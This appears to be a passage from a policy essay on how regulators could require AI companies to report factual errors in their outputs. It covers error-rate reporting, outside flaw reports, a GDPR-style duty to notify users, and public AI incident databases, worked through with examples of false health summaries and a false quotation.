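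GovAI recommends that reporting laws include near misses and specify which data companies must preserve. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious incidents, and checks that companies carry out their plans to fix what went wrong. With these changes, the rules would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. But none of GovAI's seven recommendations is about telling users, and near-miss reporting wouldn't cover a false answer that somebody believed.

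### Reporting a rate instead of an event

A company could report how often its system is wrong, as social media platforms report the prevalence of rule-breaking posts. The regulator would get one report a month instead of 180,000, and the publisher would spend 75 hours on the grading behind it.

European law has precedents for this. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms that use software to moderate content must publish indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate. The largest search engines must also assess the risks they pose to public health and public debate every year. The first rule shows that lawmakers are willing to ask for error figures, and a regulator could build on the yearly risk assessments, but neither rule obliges Google to publish an error rate for its health summaries.

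Under the EU's rules for medical devices, a fault can become reportable because of how often it occurs, even when no single case is serious. Besides reporting serious incidents, a manufacturer has to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency of lesser ones if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

Applied to the briefing service, the rule might work like this. In one month, graders find 45 wrong briefings in a random sample of 1,500. In the next month they find 75. The difference between the two rates, divided by its standard error, is

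$$z = \frac{0.05 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 \times \frac{2}{1500}}} \approx 2.8$$

where 0.04 is the average of the two rates. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 times. The publisher would have to report it, and the increase would mean that about 4,000 more people a day were getting a wrong briefing.

The same test would probably miss the false quotation, which appeared in 1,500 of the six million briefings the service sent that month, or 0.025%. The sample would have a 69% chance of containing no example of it. A monthly error rate is good for detecting lasting faults, but it can easily miss those that engineers fix within hours. The regulator would therefore also need the publisher's corrections log.

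A single rate for everything would also hide the liver summaries among millions of harmless answers about football and recipes, so Google would have to report on health questions separately. Agnoli and colleagues have already shown, from outside Google, how that might be done.

Companies could report fewer errors by choosing a favorable definition of an error or by checking carelessly. A regulator could reduce this by setting the definition for each type of service and having an auditor regrade part of the sample.

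### Letting outsiders report flaws

An incident report describes something that has happened. A flaw report describes the conditions under which a system goes wrong, so a researcher can file one before anybody gets hurt.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems, modelled on computer security, where researchers routinely tell companies about weaknesses in their software. The proposal includes a standard form, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company whose system might have the same flaw.

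The centre would be particularly useful for factual errors. If Google's summaries give everyone the ranges for men, other companies' assistants may well do the same, since they draw on many of the same web pages. At present, a small charity would have to test each assistant and find a contact at each company.

The charities' report on the liver summaries was in effect a flaw report, and the problem was still there six months later. Project Zero, a Google security team that looks for weaknesses in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a weakness before it publishes the details, about half as long as the charities waited.

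Delaying publication of a security flaw stops criminals from exploiting it while the company repairs it. A wrong range for a liver test gives criminals nothing to exploit, so there is much less reason to delay. The charities could reasonably publish at once, and a company's deadline to respond could run from the day it receives the report. By then, the company would have to say whether it agreed, what it had changed and how it had tested the repair.

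Flaw reporting has limits. Outsiders can find only what they can reproduce, and the false quotation would have been hard to reproduce because it lasted five hours and each subscriber sees only one briefing. Companies would also receive many weak reports, some written by chatbots, as IPSO did. And a flaw report doesn't show how many people received the error, so that number has to come from the company's records.

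### A duty to tell users

The simplest change would be to copy the GDPR's rule on data breaches. An organisation must tell people without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement that informs them equally well.

A similar rule for AI outputs could apply when a company has confirmed a false answer that threatens someone's health, finances, legal rights or chance to vote. It would have covered the liver summaries but, most of the time, not the false quotation. That limit seems right for a legal duty, because a press council's code is better suited to ordinary political errors.

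The requirement to make a public announcement is important because if a company had to either notify users individually or post a prominent notice to everyone, it couldn't escape the duty by deleting its records, as it can under Article 19 of the GDPR.

Companies might respond by avoiding confirmation. A lawyer could tell staff not to investigate a complaint, because only confirmed errors trigger the duty. The rule would need a time limit for investigating credible complaints, and it would work better alongside the monthly sample, in which graders are bound to confirm some errors.

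### What public databases can do

Several organisations already collect reports of AI failures voluntarily. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors turn them into public entries. It includes alleged harms and near misses, with no minimum number of victims. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases by automatically scanning news articles.

Both are more open than the official systems. A journalist can read the entries, and a company can't keep a failure out by deciding that it was below some threshold. Both also tend to group reports by event, so 1,500 differently worded quotations would make one entry.

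But the OECD's monitor can't include a failure that no news outlet has covered, and the AI Incident Database depends heavily on press reports too. This suits the liver summaries, which The Guardian investigated, and the faults in Claude, about which Anthropic published a long account. It suits personalised outputs in general very badly. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 would recognise a false quotation and tell a journalist. If a newspaper printed it for 200,000 readers, about 20 of them would do so. With 1,500 faulty briefings, the chance that even one person would is

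$$1 - 0.9999^{1500} \approx 14\%$$

and the journalist would still have to believe her.

The databases also can't show whether AI systems are getting better or worse. The number of entries will rise if more people use chatbots or editors become more interested in stories about them, and may fall when wrong answers stop being news. A well-known company will attract more entries than an obscure one with the same error rate. Most reports don't give the number of wrong outputs, let alone the number of right ones.

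Companies could make the databases much more useful by submitting entries from their own corrections logs, along with the number of outputs affected and the total number produced in the same period. The OECD's form would be a reasonable basis for a common format. A publisher has little reason to volunteer this information while its competitors don't, so a press council or regulator would probably have to require it as a condition of membership or supervision.
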